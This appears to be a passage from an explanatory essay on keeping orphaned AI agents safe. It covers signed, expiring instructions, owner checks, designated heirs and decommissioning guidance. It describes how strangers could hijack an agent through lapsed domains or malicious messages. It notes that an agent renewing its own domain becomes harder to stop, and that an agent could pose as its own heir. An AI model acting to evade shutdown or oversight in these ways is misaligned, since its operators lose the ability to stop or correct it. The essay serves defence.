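Pinning would protect the repository, the package and the model, and the agent could keep working if it had its own copies. Pinned code doesn't receive security fixes, but nobody would have published any after day 0.

The instructions are meant to change, so the consultant could instead sign each version with a private key, and the agent could check the signature with a public key it already has. A stranger who registers the domain can replace the page but can't sign the new one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic signatures for commands and instructions.

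A signature by itself doesn't stop a stranger from putting an old, genuine page back online. The agencies also recommend checking that messages are fresh, which the agent could do by requiring three things of every page:

- The signature is valid.
- The page's serial number is no lower than that of the last page the agent accepted.
- The page has not passed its expiry date.

The expiry date also limits how long the agent can run without an operator. If the consultant signed the last page on day 0 and made it valid for 30 days, the agent would stop on day 30, before any of its names became available. The agencies recommend expiry dates for credentials and delegated tasks, and the same method works for instructions.

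An expiry date could also stop a useful agent while its operator is in hospital. A later date reduces that risk but leaves the agent unsupervised for longer. In this example, the consultant could safely allow up to about 90 days, but only if they knew when every payment was due to run out.

This protection depends on where the consultant keeps the private key. If the key is in an online account that relies on email at the lapsed domain, a stranger who registers the domain may also be able to obtain the key.

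### Agents that check or renew their names

The agent could check who holds its bucket and its repository before using them, with AWS's bucket owner condition for the bucket and GitHub's permanent ID numbers for the repository.

Domains are harder to check. A domain registered again after deletion has a new creation date in the public record, so the agent could compare dates. But an auctioned domain keeps its old date and would pass this check. Signed instructions are more reliable because they don't depend on who holds the domain.

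An agent with access to money and the registrar account could instead renew the domain itself. As long as the agent could pay, the domain would not lapse and no stranger could register it. But renewal would also make the agent harder to stop, because there would be no outage that might alert a customer or a relative. The agent would continue to follow instructions that nobody had reviewed since day 0.

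It would also give the agent more power than it needs to answer customers' questions. Anyone who gained control of the agent in another way, such as through a malicious message, might be able to transfer the domain or spend the money. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to give agents only the access they need for their tasks. For most operators, paying for several years in advance is safer than giving the agent a payment card.

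### When a stranger means well

A rule that blocks reuse also blocks people who want to help. If one of the shops realised what had happened and registered the consultant's domain on the first possible day, it could publish an instruction telling the agent to shut down. If domains never became available again, the shop could not do this, and the agent would run on its old instructions until day 300.

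Researchers have protected ordinary software the same way, by registering abandoned bucket and package names before attackers could. Eriksen's registration of `react-codeshift` had the same effect. A registry could also protect these names by permanently retiring them, but only if it did so before an attacker registered them.

The objection is reasonable, but it is a poor argument for giving names to whoever asks first. An attacker who watches expiry dates will usually be faster than a shop that has just noticed strange replies to its customers. The shop would also do better to ask the hosting company to stop the server. That isn't possible if the agent runs on a blockchain designed so that nobody can shut it down, and a well-meaning takeover may then be the only remedy.

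The consultant could avoid the race by choosing a successor in advance. Hu and Fangting explore this idea through a fictional technical standard dated 2035, which requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. If no heir comes forward, the community votes for a new owner. They also point out weaknesses in their design. A thief could forge evidence that a living owner had died, and an agent could use false identities to become its own heir.

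Ordinary services need simpler arrangements. The consultant could add a trusted colleague as a second owner of the Python package and give the same person access to the domain and cloud accounts. The colleague would need to act quickly, because neither customers nor AWS support staff can delete anything in a suspended AWS account. From day 45, the colleague would have to pay the consultant's debts before shutting anything down there.

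### Guidance on retiring agents

The agencies' guidance of May 2026 has sections on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but none on retiring them. It does advise organisations to keep a register of authorised agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and deny access to any not on it. This would find an unregistered agent, but a registered one whose owner had left could pass the comparison for years.

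*Decommission*, part of the agentic AI supplement to an Australian government standard, requires government agencies to shut down an agent's processes securely, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and other resources. The choice between removing and repurposing matters for names, because deleting a storage bucket may let a stranger claim its name within hours, whereas emptying the bucket and keeping it does not. An agency that follows the standard should therefore decide separately what to do with each name.

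Quickly shutting off an agent's credentials is also not enough. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes between revoking an agent's access, which ends its current session, and permanently removing its identity from every system that trusts it. An agent whose access is only revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships, which someone could use later. The dormant agents in the Arrakis study show how often such access remains after the work stops.

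Some software can carry out part of this process. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that retires an agent by deleting its authority, so nothing can run as that agent again. If the agent has created others, the system retires those too, starting with the most distant descendants. The retired agent's memory remains until a separate step removes it. Somebody still has to start the process, and the system doesn't control an agent's domain or package name.

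*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes institutions for an economy of autonomous agents, but lists how to archive and retire dormant agents as an unsolved problem. Without a procedure for this, their identities, reputations and contracts would stay on the blockchain after their work had finished.

Even a good procedure may go unused. *Decommissioning AI Agents* (2026), a post by Kovrr, which sells risk-management software, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. The post argues that retirement is most likely to fail when a project is cancelled, because the agent can still log in to company systems after its staff have been reassigned and its funding has ended. This argument doesn't depend on the forecast being exact.

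An operator who has time to close down should stop the agent before giving up any of its names, then remove its credentials and any triggers that could restart it. The operator can then empty the bucket, archive the package and leave the free accounts open. The domain needs the most care because keeping it costs money every year. The operator should keep renewing it until no forgotten copy of the agent could still be running.
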